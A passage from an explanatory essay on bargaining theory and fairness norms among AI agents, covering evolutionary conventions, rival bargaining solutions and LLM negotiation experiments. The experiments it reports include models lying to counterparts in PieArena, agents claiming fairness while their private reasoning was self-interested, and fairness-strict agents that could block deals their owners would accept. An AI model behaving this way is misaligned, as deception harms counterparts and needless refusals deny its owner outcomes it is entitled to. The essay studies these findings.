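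The equal split is the most obvious focal point, but it can be wasteful. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), LLM agents negotiating over shared resources asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds. In almost half of those rounds, the outcome was worse than the best available because the agents' projects had different needs.

### How a population could learn to share equally

Conventions may also develop from experience. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a population in which each member always demands the same share of a resource, either 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 (8, 12 or 16 of the cluster's hours). Members meet at random, and those that earn more leave more offspring, so successful demands spread.

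An agent that demands 8 hours always gets them. One that demands 12 succeeds unless it meets a demand for 16, and one that demands 16 succeeds only against a demand for 8. Nearly three quarters of all possible starting mixtures lead to a population in which everyone demands 12.

The other starting points lead to a trap in which half the population demands 8 hours and half demands 16. The modest agents get 8 hours every time and the greedy ones get 16 half the time, so both average 8. A newcomer that demanded 12 would succeed only against the modest half and average 6, so it could not spread. Everyone averages a third less than under equal division, but no agent can do better by changing only its own demand.

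Skyrms's solution to the trap is to let similar agents meet more often than they would by chance. In this example, suppose a fixed share of meetings is between agents with the same demand and the rest are random. Once that share exceeds one in six, agents that demand 12 can invade because they do well against each other. Similar agents might meet more often if copies of one AI model dealt mostly with other copies. But this is an extra assumption, and greedy agents would rather seek out modest ones.

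### Why rare mistakes favour Nash's solution

The economist H. Peyton Young proposed a different model in 1993, in which agents learn from precedent:

1. One agent from each of two populations, such as buyers and sellers, meet to divide something. Each looks at a random sample of recent deals.
2. Each assumes that its opponent will behave like the opponents in the sample, and makes the demand that would do best against them.
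3. Occasionally, an agent makes a random demand instead.

Once every sample shows the same division, that division is a convention, and only a run of mistakes can overturn it. Suppose each agent samples 48 deals, and agents in A's role usually get 16 hours and those in B's role eight. If three of the 48 opponents in A's sample mistakenly demanded nine hours, A could expect 16 × 45/48 = 15 hours by asking for 16. Asking for 15 would get A the same amount for certain, so three mistakes are enough to make A willing to concede an hour. An hour is a larger fraction of B's share, so it takes six mistakes to make B willing to concede one.

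| Convention (hours for A and B) | Mistakes that would make A concede an hour | Mistakes that would make B concede an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 and 16 | 6 | 3 |

The equal division is the hardest to upset, because making either side concede takes four mistakes, while three can upset either of the other two conventions. If mistakes are rare, four in one sample are much less likely than three, so in the very long run the population stays near 12 hours each most of the time. With other utilities, the same comparison of proportional losses leads to a division close to Nash's solution. Better knowledge of precedent acts like bargaining power, so if A's population sampled 96 deals and B's still sampled 48, the long-run division would move to 16 hours for A and eight for B.

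### How labels create unequal conventions

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated a similar process in which agents could demand 30%, 50% or 70% of a resource. Each agent remembered its recent opponents' demands and usually made the best reply to them. When all the agents looked alike, most runs could settle in one of two ways. Either everyone learned to demand half, or agents demanded 30% or 70% and never learned to compromise, much as in Skyrms's trap. In the second case, the average share was about a quarter of the resource, half of what equal division would have given.

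Axtell and colleagues then gave half the agents a dark label and half a light one. The labels had no effect on ability or payoffs, but agents could remember how each group had behaved. In one run, agents learned to share equally within their own group, but dark agents took 70% when bargaining with light ones. Light agents expected dark ones to demand 70%, so their best reply was to accept 30%, which made 70% the best demand for dark agents. In another run, members of the dominant group shared equally with each other, while members of the other group kept fighting among themselves.

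Like Young's original model, this one favours equality in the long run, but getting there can take a very long time. With only ten agents, a memory of 13 meetings and a 10% rate of random demands, an unlabelled population took more than 100,000 periods on average to escape the quarrelsome state. The wait grew exponentially with both memory and population size. Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure how long unequal conventions between labelled groups lasted, because escapes were too rare. For most practical purposes, the starting point may matter more than which division is favoured in the long run. Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, found that in simple models of cultural evolution, inequity between groups is much more likely to emerge than equity.

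Which division prevails in the long run also depends on how agents learn and what mistakes they make. *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models* (Binmore, Samuelson and Young, 2003) shows that two ways of choosing best replies lead to different conditions for long-run stability. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) assumes that agents are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more, and derives new solutions for the demand game. If the parties must name exactly the same contract, random mistakes usually favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but if agents err only by asking for more, their mistakes favour the Nash solution. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* (2022) argues that Skyrms's results change greatly if genes determine the agents' demands. These models explain how a convention could arise, but we can't use them to predict which one without knowing how real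 agents learn.

### What LLM agents demand

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) contains the broadest test of LLMs in the demand game. The study covers 25 models and 38 games. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% of the total on average, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models from different developers played each other, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%.

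Most of these agents were therefore more likely to ask for too little than too much. Two agents that each demanded 41% would leave 18% unclaimed, or more than four of the cluster's 24 hours. These are averages, so demands may still have clashed in particular rounds, and Affonso doesn't report how often agents agreed. Both problems occurred in an example game in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026). Microsoft's Phi-3-medium first asked for 40 cents of a dollar while the other player asked for 50, leaving ten cents unclaimed. In the next round they asked for 45 and 75 cents, and both got nothing.

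Affonso also found that models' cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, but that more cooperative models did not demand less when bargaining. This supports Stastny and colleagues' point that success in social dilemmas does little to predict how agents bargain.

LLM agents seem to follow precedent. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups allocated points over ten rounds. When the researchers supplied a history of equal treatment, favouritism almost disappeared. When the history showed agents favouring the other group, all fifteen models also favoured the other group. In the original task, agents divided points between two others at no cost to themselves, so the results are weaker evidence about what agents would demand for themselves.

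LLM populations may also abandon conventions faster than Axtell and colleagues' simulated agents. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six agents that always used a new name got a population of 24 to adopt it within 162 interactions. But this was a single run, and the agents lost nothing by switching names. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In its audit of earlier LLM societies, many reported group effects disappeared or reversed under better controls, such as hiding the experiment's purpose from the agents.

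### When two conventions meet

Suppose A comes from a population where its side has always received 16 hours, and B comes from one where the two sides have always shared equally. A asks for 16 hours, B asks for 12, and both get nothing, although each made the best reply to everything it had seen. If A expected 12 hours and B expected 8, they would instead leave 4 hours unused.

Agents that learn would eventually adjust. If each remembers its last 48 opponents, A would do better by asking for 12 hours when more than a quarter of those opponents had demanded 12. That would take 13 failed meetings in a row, wasting 13 days of cluster time. B would need 17 failures before asking for eight hours looked better than asking for 12, so A would give in first. If their developers had fixed their behaviour before deployment, neither would ever adjust.

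Agents from different developers may find it especially hard to settle on the same division. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinated much better than mixed groups, because their answers were less varied. Tests that pair models only within a family could therefore make their conventions look more widely shared than they are.

Agents could prevent many of these clashes by talking first. When Cooper and colleagues let only one player send a non-binding message, the pair settled on that player's preferred outcome in 96% of games. But if both agents can send messages, each can announce its own convention, and they have to bargain over which to follow. This bargaining is harder if an agent treats its division as a matter of principle and not just habit.

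## What if each agent has a different idea of a fair deal?

Suppose A's developer trained it to use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, under which both agents get the same fraction of their best outcome, while B's developer trained it to equalise gains. A claims 14.4 of the cluster's 24 hours and B claims 16. These claims add up to 6.4 hours more than are available, and if neither agent backs down, both get nothing.

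Each agent can defend its claim with a rule that treats both sides alike. They also agree on the facts, so telling them more about each other wouldn't help. A could fully understand B's reasoning and still think equal fractions are fairer than equal gains. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, a conflict between agents that apply different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial agreements.

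The loss can be much larger than the disagreement. If B used Nash's rule, it would claim 12 hours, only 2.4 more than A thinks it should have. In a single round of simultaneous demands, they would still lose all 24 hours. In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) measured how far apart the rules are and found that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions were close to each other and to a third that Howard Raiffa proposed in 1953, while the utilitarian solution had problem cases. Agents that can talk may therefore find some differences of principle much easier to resolve than others.

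It also matters which agent holds which rule. If A believed in equal gains and B in equal fractions, A would ask for 8 hours and B for 9.6, leaving 6.4 hours unclaimed. But people tend to interpret a case in their own favour, as in the mock lawsuit over the motorcycle accident, and developers might likewise choose rules that favour their own agents.

### Which demands are reasonable?

Stastny and colleagues call a demand unreasonable if no impartial welfare function supports it. An impartial function gives an outcome the same score when the players swap utilities. Suppose two players must choose between (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player would prefer (1, 11), but no impartial function supports that demand. Swapping the utilities in (15, 10) gives (10, 15), which must score the same as (15, 10), and both players do better at (10, 15) than at (1, 11).

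In the asymmetric concert game, by contrast, an agent can reasonably demand either concert, because the utilitarian rule favours Bach, with payoffs of (4, 1), and the egalitarian rule favours Stravinsky, with payoffs of (2, 2).

### What happens when separately trained agents meet

Stastny and colleagues tested two learning algorithms. In the first, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the developer chooses a welfare function. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises this function, and switches to punishing the other player when it detects a defection. In the second, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what the other learns, without using an explicit welfare function.

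Researchers compared self-play, in which agents trained together play each other, with cross-play between agents trained separately. In two social dilemmas, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In two bargaining problems, agents did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play when they had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones.

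One of these bargaining problems was a repeated version of the concert game. In the other, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. They can take some coins only by stepping on them together, and each of the remaining coins can be taken only by the agent of the same colour. The total reward is highest if they always take the shared coins, but one agent benefits more from these than the other. Under a rule based on both total reward and equality, the agent that benefits less can take some coins alone.

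The table shows cross-play scores for tit-for-tat agents in the coin game. A score of 1 means the agents did as well as possible by at least one of the two rules, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

| First agent's rules | Second agent: total reward | Second agent: equality | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

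When the first agent maximised total reward and the second valued equality, the score was 0.12. When the rules were swapped, it was 0.92, probably because each agent then held the rule that favoured the other. Some tit-for-tat agents also mistook the other agent's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

Nobody had given the LOLA agents a fairness principle, but separate training runs in the concert game still settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. Two developers with the same values could therefore create incompatible agents by accident.

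These were small agents in simple games, and each had full knowledge of the other's rewards. Real developers might also train their systems on different models of the world, and agreeing on a welfare function wouldn't resolve that difference.

### The price of flexibility

One remedy is to let agents switch between norms. Stastny and colleagues call such agents norm-adaptive. Their flexible version of tit-for-tat starts with one rule from a set. If the other agent seems to be following a different rule, it picks again at random, and it punishes only what it still considers defection. Suppose both players in the concert game accept the utilitarian and egalitarian rules and pick again after each mismatch. They have an even chance of matching each time, so on average they miss one concert before they agree.

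In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of rules did not overlap. In the coin game, making the first agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.91. Making only the second agent flexible raised it to 0.69.

But a flexible agent gives in to a rigid one. If player 2 accepts only the egalitarian rule, a flexible player 1 always ends up at Stravinsky. The next table shows the players' average payoffs once they have settled, assuming two flexible players are equally likely to settle on either concert.

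| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 egalitarian only |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 utilitarian only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of the game of Chicken. Each developer wants its own agent to be rigid and the other's to be flexible, but if both choose rigidity, both get nothing. Choosing how flexible to make an agent is therefore also a bargaining problem.

Stastny and colleagues proved that agents can't fully escape this trade-off. Suppose player 2 follows an egalitarian policy that is part of an equilibrium. Player 1 can't get more than 2 against it, because otherwise it would have a reason to leave that equilibrium. Similarly, player 2 can't get more than 1 against a utilitarian player 1. So when the egalitarian and utilitarian policies meet, the players can't do better than (2, 1). An agent that wants to do better against opponents with other norms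 has to make concessions that those opponents could exploit.

The result can also be much worse than (2, 1). If each agent responds to any departure from its own norm by punishing the other forever, both can end up with no more than they could get against an opponent trying to hurt them.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a way to cooperate with agents who honestly disagree about fairness without rewarding those who only pretend to. Suppose two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives them (12, 12) in total and mutual defection gives them (8, 8). The second agent offers a deal worth (9, 14). The first would get 1 more by accepting than from mutual defection, but then any agent that could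 predict its acceptance would offer it the same deal.

Yudkowsky proposes that an agent accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side gets less than it would under the deal the agent considers fair. Suppose the first agent thinks (12, 12) is fair and the second thinks (11, 13) is fair. The first could accept (10, 11), because the second would have got 12 by agreeing to the first agent's idea of fairness and so gains nothing by exaggerating. Each agent would prepare a series of such deals, for example (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), each less fair to itself than the last and also worse for the other side. The agents should be able to find a deal they both accept unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart.

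A commenter on the post suggested a simpler method, accepting the unfair deal with only some probability. Suppose B thinks A's fair share of the cluster is 8 hours, and A insists on 12. If B accepts with probability 2/3, A expects 12 × 2/3 = 8 hours, which is what B considers fair. If B accepts slightly less often, A does worse by insisting on 12 than by asking for 8.

| A's demand (hours) | B's chance of accepting | A's expected hours | B's expected hours | Expected idle hours |
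|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 12 | 66.7% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 14.4 | 55.6% | 8 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 40% | 8 | 1.6 | 14.4 |

This way of resisting exploitation sacrifices a lot. When A asks for 12 hours, B gets 8 hours on average instead of the 16 it considers fair, and A gets 8 on average instead of 12. If A sincerely believes in its claim and won't change it, B's refusals hurt both agents and are worthwhile only if they influence what A's developer or B's later opponents demand.

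B must also be able to commit to its policy, because once A has made a final demand of 12 hours, B would do better to accept. Yudkowsky assumed that the agents know each other's source code, so A would know B's policy in advance. A reputation could have the same effect. People who refuse low offers in the ultimatum game may be protecting themselves in a similar way. If they refuse such an offer half the time, the proposer gets, on average, no more than an equal split would give.

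### Giving each side what the other thinks is fair

Another commenter, Stuart Armstrong, argued that the agents could do better if each got the share that the other considers fair for it. If A thinks that both should have 12 hours and B thinks that A should have 8, A gets 8 hours and B gets 12. A does as well as it would with random refusals, B gets four more hours, and only four hours are wasted. A can't gain by claiming more, because A's share depends only on B's idea of fairness. In the concert game, this method would give (2, 1), the same limit that Stastny and colleagues derived.

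Other commenters objected that agents would have no reason to be generous. If A said that B's fair share was only 2 hours, B would lose 10 hours and A would lose nothing. A spiteful agent might do this, or one that wanted to make a threat. Yudkowsky's descending series avoids the problem because an agent that makes a more skewed claim also gets less itself. One commenter thought that even a tiny penalty would be enough, in which case the agents could come very close to Armstrong's outcome.

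The agents will be tempted to share the four wasted hours afterwards, which creates another problem. Suppose they always split leftover hours equally. A then ends up with 10 hours and B with 14. But if A had claimed that 20 hours was its fair share, B would have started with only 4 hours, and A would have ended up with 14 after they split the 12 leftover hours. A gains half an hour for every extra hour it claims, so sharing the leftovers equally brings back the incentive to exaggerate.

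*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) develops a formal version of this approach called nonexploited bargaining. Each agent has a "fair set" of outcomes it doesn't consider exploitative. It must be able to keep the outcome in this set whatever the other agents do, using responses that satisfy a continuity condition. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the agents' fair sets overlap. The agents choose an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in the overlap.

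In one example, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 1 if both cooperate. Each agent thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to fall short of 0.8 by a tenth of a unit. The best outcome that both accept gives each agent about 0.77, which is slightly less than the 0.8 the other considers fair and well below the 1 they would each get by cooperating.

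The fair sets overlap because they include wasteful outcomes. The flexible agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments aimed only for outcomes that were best by one of their rules, so their sets could have no outcomes in common.

### Could the agents bargain over the principle?

A and B could try to agree on a principle before they divide the hours, which economists call meta-bargaining. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) describes one procedure. Each agent names a bargaining rule and claims what that rule gives it. If the claims are incompatible, the agents discard every outcome that gives either of them more than it claimed. They then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes, and repeat.

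Suppose A names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B names Nash's. A claims 14.4 hours and B claims 12. Each agent's claim becomes the most it can get, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives A only 13.1 hours. The rule gives A 12.5 hours in the next round, and A's claims keep falling towards 12. B's claim stays at 12 hours because Nash's rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the discarded outcomes don't affect its result.

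Van Damme let the agents name only rules that satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence of units and a condition on attitudes to risk. Nash's is the only one of these rules that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, Trockel (2002) designed a procedure that lets the agents name any rule and still supports Nash's.

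Van Damme's restriction excludes the equal-gains rule because it depends on the units of utility. If B could name that rule anyway, B's claim would stay at 16 hours, and A's claims under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would fall towards 8. If A switched to Nash's rule, A would keep claiming 12 hours and B 16, so they would never agree.

*A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) proposes a procedure that leads to the Pareto frontier by improving the disagreement point. At each stage, each agent secures the smaller of the two amounts that the agents' rules assign to it, and the agents then apply their rules to the remaining hours. If A names equal fractions and B names equal gains, A first secures 8 hours and B secures 9.6, and their shares approach 10.6 and 13.4. If A named the utilitarian rule instead, its share would approach all 24 hours. Without limits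 on the rules that agents can name, the procedure rewards A for choosing an extreme one.

A and B would therefore have to agree on a procedure first, and each would prefer one that favours its own rule. Stastny and colleagues describe such procedures as higher-order norms, which agents can also disagree about. Negotiating over procedures might still help, since developers may find it easier to agree on one if they don't yet know which side it will favour.

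### Do current models disagree about fairness?

Models from different developers divide gains differently. When Liang and Xu had copies of the same model negotiate, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Yet when they paired top models from different companies, all 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. The differences affected which model gained more. Between Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, the buyer got 79% of the surplus when Gemini was buying and 61% when Qwen was.

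These differences may reflect bargaining habits rather than principles. When Qwen3-Max played itself, the buyer got 91% of the surplus, which looks more like weak selling than a belief that buyers deserve more. The agents also had up to ten rounds to adjust to each other, unlike players who make a single demand.

Flexibility may explain why these negotiations so rarely fail. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models tended to make concessions and accept most offers, while people's concessions depended more on fairness norms. But this flexibility may also make agents easier to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), which covers over 5,000 games and more than 30 models, more capable models increased the total gains but also took more from weaker opponents.

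In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) told three 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to divide items fairly between other people. The models achieved 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value, but scored only 17% to 36% on a measure of preventing envy, where 100% means that nobody would envy anyone else's share if one item were removed from it. An algorithm that maximises the product of people's utilities scored 100% on this measure and achieved 86% of the highest total value. All three models therefore leaned towards the utilitarian rule of maximising total value, which suggests that models from different developers don't always have different norms.

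Models seem to use stricter standards of fairness when they are one of the parties. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 150 people with those of models playing one of four pirates sharing ten items. When asked whether a share was acceptable, people said yes 73% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra 30%. Most models accepted a share if no other pirate had one they would prefer, but they were much less willing than people to accept shares that met only weaker standards of fairness. When items can't be split, a perfectly fair division often doesn't exist, so Han and colleagues warn that such an agent could block deals that its owner would have accepted.

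The models' standards also depended on the question they were asked. Han and colleagues analysed the reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models often compared it with an equal fraction of the total value or with the other pirates' shares. When asked whether to swap shares, they usually considered only their own gain, unless they already had the share they liked best. Two copies of the same model could therefore apply different principles if their owners described the task differently.

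An agent may also claim a principle of fairness that it doesn't hold. Liang and Xu found that some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning was self-interested. If B can't tell whether A sincerely believes in equal fractions, B has reason to resist A's claim as it would resist a bluff. Other agents' dishonesty then hurts A even if A is sincere.

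## What changes when a deal has many issues or many parties?

So far, A and B have divided a single resource. Once they have used all the hours, one can gain only if the other loses. With several issues, they can also both gain by trading concessions, and a prompt and even-handed deal may miss much of that gain. With a third party, they also have to settle whose agreement a deal requires.

### Trading across issues

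Suppose the cluster's daytime and night-time hours are separate issues. The daytime hours are worth 7 in total to A and 3 to B, and the night-time hours are worth 3 to A and 7 to B. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. If A takes the daytime hours and B takes the night-time hours, each gets 7.

This trade has the highest sum, the highest product and the highest minimum, and it gives both agents 70% of their best outcome. A and B would therefore accept it whichever of the four main bargaining solutions each favored. But they could easily miss it by settling one issue at a time. If they applied Nash's rule to the days and the nights separately, they would split each evenly.

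Negotiation researchers call such a trade logrolling. Each side concedes on the issues it values less in return for gains on the issues it values more. In an example from *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. The first values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at 0. The second values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0. If the first takes the books and the second takes the hat, each gets 6 and neither gives up anything it wants. They both want the balls, and taking one each brings both agents to 8. Looking for such joint gains is called integrative negotiation, while haggling over the balls is distributive negotiation.

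The parties can also gain from having different forecasts if they sign a contingent contract, whose terms depend on a future event. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests based on business-school cases, includes one in which an inventor licenses a health product to a firm. The firm can pay part of the price immediately and part as a bonus if regulators approve the product, and the inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm. Suppose the inventor puts the chance at 80% and the firm puts it at 20%. If they replace $5 million of the immediate payment with a $10 million bonus, each expects to be $3 million better off.

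This difference in forecasts makes a deal easier, although at least one side's forecast must be wrong. In a lawsuit, a similar difference could prevent a settlement. The bonus also tests whether the inventor is sincere, because an inventor who privately put the chance of approval at 30% would value the bonus at only $3 million and would rather have the $5 million.

### Why good packages are hard to find

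People often make the fixed-pie error of assuming that whatever helps the other side must hurt them, so they see no reason to look for trades. The error can even lead both sides to give up something they both want. In one of the hiring cases in *PieArena*, the recruiter and the candidate can both prefer more work in the office. A recruiter who assumed that the candidate wanted to work from home might offer remote work as a concession, which would leave both worse off.

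A and B could avoid this error by telling each other their priorities, but each has a reason to stay silent. Suppose A admits that the days are worth 7 to it and the nights 3, while B reveals nothing. B can then demand all the nights and two sevenths of the days. A gets 5, the same as under the even split, and B gets about 7.9. The deal is efficient, but B has taken the whole gain from A's honesty. If both agents fear this, both may keep quiet and settle for 5 each.

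The number of possible packages also grows exponentially with the number of issues. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), LLM agents negotiate over five issues with four options each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 packages. With ten such issues, there would be more than a million.

This growth is not a serious obstacle if the value of each issue is independent of the others and somebody knows everyone's scores. That person can then choose the best option for one issue at a time. One party in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* can score at most 100 points, and 70 of them come from two issues, so it could give way on the other three and lose at most 30. This shortcut fails when issues interact. In the same hiring case, only one of the three start dates allows the candidate to have a special assignment. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes finding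 efficient deals as a hard computational problem when issues depend on each other.

Negotiators have ways to find trades without full disclosure. One is to offer several packages at once, all worth the same to the side making the offer. A could let B choose between these two:

- A takes all the days and B takes all the nights. This is worth 7 to each of them.
- A takes all the nights and four sevenths of the days. This is also worth 7 to A, but only about 1.3 to B.

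B's choice of the first package shows A that B cares more about the nights. A can trust this choice more than a statement from B, because B would lose a lot by choosing the other package to mislead A.

A mediator can also work from a single text, a draft deal that belongs to neither side. The mediator suggests changes and keeps those that both sides accept. Starting from the even split, moving a tenth of the days to A and a tenth of the nights to B gives each agent another 0.4. After five of these changes, both have 7, and neither has had to say how much it values anything. However, a series of small changes can miss a large gain. If A's work needs whole days, an extra tenth may be worthless to A even though a full exchange would help it. Either side might also refuse a good change, hoping for a better one.

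### Language models against business students

PieArena measures how much of the possible surplus negotiators find. In its main test of joint gains, a firm and a candidate for a consultant job have six rounds to agree on six issues, including salary, signing bonus and city. The candidate has debts and values a signing bonus more than the same amount of salary, while the bonus costs the firm only slightly more. Both can therefore gain by replacing some of the salary with a bonus.

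The table shows what share of the maximum surplus each pair achieved on average. The last column shows results for models with a planning aid that prompted them to track the other side's preferences and choose tactics for each round.

| Negotiators | On their own | With the planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| Two MBA students | 0.874 | Not tested |
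| Two copies of Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

The 23 pairs of students were finishing a negotiation course. These averages cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, so they measure missed trades, not impasse. Claude Opus 4.5's results varied very little, which suggests that its copies kept settling for similar incomplete deals. With the planning aid, no model did significantly worse than the students.

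Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In matches against other models, Grok 3 calculated correctly only about 15% of the time, with or without the planning aid. Yet when copies of Grok 3 bargained with each other, the aid raised the surplus they found from 0.854 to 0.962, perhaps because it led them to take the other side's preferences into account.

A model can miss joint gains and still do well for its owner. When different models played each other over several issues without the planning aid, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest estimated skill, though its lead over the next few models was within the margin of error. This ranking is based on the two sides' shares of the surplus, not on the size of the surplus.

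GPT-5 also negotiated directly with students. In a property sale where only the price was negotiable, it got 60.3% of the surplus on average. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of this advantage may have come from its role. In a hiring case with seven issues, the students got 53.8%, and the difference from GPT-5's share was not statistically significant. The students had just received coaching on this type of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the planning aid.

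Zhu, Cui and colleagues also measured how often the models lied. Across three cases, the rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 22.6% for GPT-5 and 11.3% for Grok 4. Many models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 50.4% in the price negotiation and 23.3% in cases with several issues. With only a price to discuss, a negotiator has little to argue with except claims the other side can't check, such as having a quote from a competitor. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied less when price was the only issue.

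Models that lied more than their opponents got larger shares, but the effect was small. By the study's estimate, a model that always lied would get about three percentage points more against a model that never lied than against one that also always lied.

GPT-5's near-perfect score may not carry over to other negotiations. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) covers 160 tasks in which LLM buyers and sellers usually reached agreement, but only 21.2% of Claude's deals and 14.5% of GPT-5.4's came within 5% of the maximum surplus. Just over 8% of each model's deals were both efficient and fairly even.

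### When everyone has to agree

Suppose a third agent, C, joins A and B. An hour is worth the same to all three, none has a cap, and they take turns proposing how to divide the 24 hours. A deal requires all three to agree.

With two patient agents, alternating offers have one credible outcome. With three, Avner Shaked showed that any division can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium if a gain keeps at least half its value from one round to the next. *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) sets out the strategies. Take an extreme case in which everyone expects C to get all 24 hours, and the discount factor is 0.9. If A proposed eight hours each instead, the following would happen:

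1. At least one of the other agents must be getting less than 12 hours under A's proposal. In this case both are, and the strategies pick B.
2. Everyone now expects B to get all 24 hours in the next round. This is worth 21.6 hours to B today, so B refuses A's proposal.
3. In the next round, B proposes to take everything. A and C accept because they expect nothing if they refuse.

A therefore gains nothing by proposing a fairer division. If B were the only other agent, A could defeat this threat by offering B slightly more than 21.6 hours and keeping the rest. With three agents, A can't offer that much to both B and C, so the other agents can always reward one of them for refusing. The division then depends on what the agents expect from each other, as it does when they state their demands simultaneously.

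A different rule can restore a unique prediction. Suppose an agent whose proposal is rejected risks losing its place in the talks, while the others stay in. *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* shows that each agent's expected payoff is then unique, and that the payoffs approach equal shares as the risk becomes small. Proposing becomes a disadvantage. Something similar happened in Belgium in 2019–2020. The largest party had the first chance to form a government, but other parties rejected its programme and eventually governed without it.

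### Majority rule

If a deal needs only two votes out of three, no single agent can block it, but any two can leave out the third. David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled this kind of bargaining in 1989. In each round, one randomly chosen member proposes a division and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, a new round begins with another random proposer.

Suppose the agents lose nothing by waiting and ignore what happened in earlier rounds. If a proposal fails, all three are in the same position again, with 24 hours to divide, so each expects eight on average. An agent will vote for any proposal that gives it at least eight hours. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it offers eight hours to one partner, keeps 16 and gives the third agent nothing.

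The shares are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These are consistent with what the agents expected, because each agent had an equal chance of getting 16, 8 or 0 hours, which averages 8.

If a failed round reduces the surplus by 10%, a vote costs only 7.2 hours. The proposer then keeps 16.8 hours under majority rule. Under unanimity, it has to pay both of the others and keeps 9.6. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) gives the general formula. If a proposal needs q votes out of n and the discount factor is d, the proposer keeps

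1 − (q − 1)d/n.

In a committee of 101 members who lose nothing by waiting, the proposer would keep just over half of the total under majority rule and about 1% under unanimity. This prediction assumes that the agents ignore the past. Without that assumption, almost any division is possible again if there are enough patient members.

Leaving out C is harsh, but it isn't a bargaining failure in itself, because A and B use all the hours. In other settings, a majority can also make a minority worse off than it would be without a deal. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that a group choosing a voting rule should weigh this danger against the time and effort needed to reach decisions. They expected a unanimity rule to be slow because each member can hold out for more.

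Majority rule also changes the value of a good fallback. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) studied committees whose talks might collapse after a failed vote, leaving each member with a fixed payoff. A higher fallback payoff always gets a member a better deal under unanimity, but can get it a worse one under majority rule. The member demands more for its vote, so the proposer may turn to someone who demands less.

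### Holding out and delay in experiments

The theory predicts that the first proposal will pass under either rule. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this with 48 Oxford students in groups of three, with each group dividing £20. The money shrank by 10% after each failed round.

| | Majority: predicted | Majority: observed | Unanimity: predicted | Unanimity: observed |
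|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's demand | 69–70% | About 60% when leaving one player out | 38–40% | Mostly 31–40% |
| Offer to a partner | 30–31% | 42% when leaving one player out | 30–31% | Almost always at least 30% |
| First-round proposals that passed | 100% | 87% | 100% | 70% |

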